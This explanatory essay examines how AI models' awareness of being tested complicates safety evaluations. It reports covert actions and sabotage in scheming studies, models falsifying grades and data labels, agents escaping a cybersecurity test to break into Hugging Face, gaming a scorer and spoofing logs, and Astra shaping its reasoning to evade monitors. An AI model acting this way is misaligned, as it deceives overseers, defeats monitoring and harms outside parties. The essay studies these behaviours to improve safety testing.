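The researchers measured scheming by *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different people had built independently of the training. The evaluations ranged from software engineering to game theory and covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and cheating. The models were not instructed to act covertly, but doing so would have served a goal they had been given, had inferred from the context or had acquired in training.

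| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Samples in which the model's reasoning mentions a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in situations well outside the training set. The effect persisted after further training on skills such as coding, which raised o4-mini's rate only to 0.8%. In the rare remaining failures, a model might ignore the specification, misrepresent it or invent new principles.

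OpenAI found a much smaller improvement in conversations representative of ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. A model that behaves well mainly in tests would produce this pattern. But OpenAI measured different conduct in these conversations, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, and the training may have transferred less well to it. OpenAI cautions that the two reductions are not directly comparable and says it doesn't fully understand the difference.

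In another experiment, the researchers first gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, which also made it much more likely to act covertly in unrelated tasks. Anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial testing found cases in which the model broke the rules to pursue the hidden goal. A model can therefore keep a goal that its developers tried to remove and still do well on most tests. The researchers did not make this model resist the anti-scheming training, though a capable schemer might resist it.

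### Altering what the model wrote about the test

Apollo Research measured evaluation awareness by counting the samples in which a model explicitly discussed a test in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave Apollo access to this reasoning, which users don't normally see.

A model's reasoning can reveal different motives behind identical actions. In one evaluation, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself deliberately underperforming, and the instructions warned that it would not be deployed if the underperformance were discovered. It sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it had correctly inferred that its alignment was being tested. In rare cases, it accepted a claim that nobody could check its reasoning and deliberately gave a false grade.

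Such examples don't show how much awareness of being tested affects conduct in general. The researchers therefore applied counterfactual variation to o3's reasoning, removing passages about a test from some chains of thought and adding them to others. The model took covert actions more often after the removals and less often after the additions.

If o3's goal were "never act covertly", these edits would have made no difference. The goal "don't act covertly in a test" doesn't fit perfectly either, because models sometimes acted covertly after correctly guessing the test's purpose. The results fit a mixed rule better, in which awareness of a test makes covert action less likely without ruling it out. The edits can't show how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

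### How many tests the model would have to recognise

Awareness rose during the training, so it might explain some of the fall in covert actions. A short calculation gives an idea of how much. Let q be the share of tests that the model recognises, a its covert rate in those tests, and u its covert rate in tests that it takes for real use. Then

measured rate = q × a + (1 − q) × u.

Suppose that the model never acts covertly in a test it recognises, so that a = 0. For o3's measured rate of 0.4%, the formula gives:

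| Share of tests recognised (q) | Covert rate in tests taken for real use (u) |
|---|---|
| 4.5%, as in o3's written reasoning | 0.42% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 97% | 13% |

If the training had left o3's covert rate at 13% when it didn't suspect a test, it would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests while mentioning this in only 4.5% of samples. This is unlikely, because Apollo found that the models often misjudged an evaluation's purpose. The training very probably reduced covert actions, but awareness of being tested explains an unknown part of the reduction.

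The calculation assumes that a model treats an unrecognised test like real use. But the model might respond to a feature the tests share with its training, such as an obvious conflict between a rule and a reward, even without recognising the test. The models with conditional misalignment responded this way to cues that resembled their training.

### Why game agents don't have this problem

Awareness of being tested also increases without any training against scheming. Apollo compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run aimed only at improving capabilities. The share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. The measure counts only written remarks, so some of the rise may come from the model writing such thoughts down more often. Even so, developers can't avoid the problem just by changing their safety training.

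This weakens discriminating tests for language-model agents in particular. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent saw only the current image of the game. It could react to an unfamiliar level, but it couldn't represent the idea "this is a test", so it couldn't follow one rule in tests and another in use. A language model has learned from text about AI and how people evaluate it, and can draw on this when a situation seems contrived.

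Tests that distinguish well between the two goals are likely to seem contrived. A tester might, for example, leave an opportunity to cheat where nobody seems to be watching. Such opportunities are rare in everyday work, so a scenario that separates the goals more clearly may also be easier for the model to recognise as a test.

### Tests made from real work

For its newer models, OpenAI mainly addresses this problem by building tests from real tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce a new final turn while another model simulated the tools. A judge comparing Astra's version with the original picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected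 if the two were indistinguishable.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the reasoning shows awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Flags for serious misconduct | 73 | 34 |

The original work, which was not a test, had an awareness rate of 0.76%, so models sometimes suspect a test when there is none.

In tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model, compared with 53% fewer overall. The difference should have been smaller in those tasks if awareness explained Astra's better conduct. This is good evidence against an explanation based on written awareness, although the counts are small. If the flags are independent, the true overall reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

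Astra showed more awareness of being tested in scenarios that testers had designed from scratch. Apollo Research tested it for three days in six environments and found written signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one environment, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because of this awareness and the short testing period.

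OpenAI also looks for cases where awareness seems to have influenced what a model did. It calls it *oversight gaming* when a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. Another language model identifies these cases by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement does not establish causation. Editing o3's reasoning gave stronger evidence because it changed the suspected cause and showed the result.

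### When awareness makes conduct worse

Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's conduct. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access.

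Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it believed the targets were fake, it might behave better in real use than in the test, but the Institute has not established whether this is so. The Institute also notes that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond their task.

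A model that believes somebody is checking its honesty has a reason to behave well, but one that believes its situation isn't real may see no reason to be careful. A single measure of "awareness" can include both beliefs, so a tester can't correct for it simply by assuming that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Developers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5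 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. The 36% makes those results harder to interpret, but doesn't show that they are misleading, since the affected choices may have had little to do with safety. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of which way, or how much, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. METR (2026), an outside research organisation that tests frontier AI models, focused its evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the model's effect on AI research and did not assess its alignment.

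Steering is one way to measure the effect. Anthropic weakened Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of a test while the model ran. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises a similar experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, in which cooperation with misuse also increased but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

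Anthropic gives two interpretations of the result for Opus 4.6. The model may be more willing to help with misuse outside tests than the tests suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, in which case it would also be cautious in real use. thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to apply the same steering to realistic misuse requests that had not made the model suspect a test. If cooperation still rose, the steering would be affecting more than awareness of tests.

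The small effect on deception is encouraging, but steering may not have fully suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. thezvi reports that it reduced the awareness Opus 4.6 expressed but, under at least some conditions, had little effect on awareness it didn't express. A model that still recognises the test internally may keep behaving as it does in tests.

### How far written reasoning can still be relied on

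The 2025 study depended on reading chains of thought, and OpenAI warned at the time that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and have unreadable reasoning. Astra's reasoning is already less informative than its predecessor's. Astra often writes less of it, or none, and leaves out the evidence a monitor would need.

In one set of tests, OpenAI changed the input to a health question and measured whether the change affected Astra's answers. The change did affect them, but Astra's chain of thought contained a rationale that looked independent of it. A tester who relied on that reasoning would have misidentified the cause of the answers. Astra's final answers did acknowledge the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

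Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an arbitrary instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about something unrelated while answering a history question, Astra described a sunlit desk and still answered correctly.

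In separate tests, OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it from monitors. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors given only its reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. A chain of thought can therefore still reveal misconduct, especially on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning, but a harmless-looking one is much weaker evidence of a harmless goal.

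This also affects the simulation based on employees' coding tasks, because OpenAI judged misconduct there from the chain of thought. Some of Astra's improvement could come from reasoning that reveals less. Judging both models by their actions alone would help check this, but would miss subtle cases.

### Inferring a motive from transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators then had to infer the agents' motive from behaviour that nobody had designed as an experiment. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, according to the report's opening in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

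OpenAI initially said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR concluded instead that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The order of events supports METR's interpretation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. Agents whose only goal was to find solutions would have had little reason to do this.

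METR's conclusion is tentative, and the records were not fully reliable. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs. The investigators therefore couldn't trust every transcript to show what an agent had done, let alone why.

Even a correct account of the agents' motive doesn't establish their broader goal. An agent that wants a high score has reason to learn how the scorer works, but so does an agent that wants to finish its assigned task and treats the scorer's approval as proof that it has. METR has called for investigations that also examine how training produced such motives, which transcripts of an incident can't show by themselves.

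The incident also suggests that a third goal could fit the anti-scheming training, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. A model with this goal would act openly when it expected a grader to check its honesty, but might cheat when it expected the grader to look only at the score. In a summary of its July 2026 paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo Research reports that the reinforcement learning used for production models increases reward-seeking. To test for this goal, researchers would have to change what a model believes its grader rewards, keep the task the same, and see whether the model's conduct changes.
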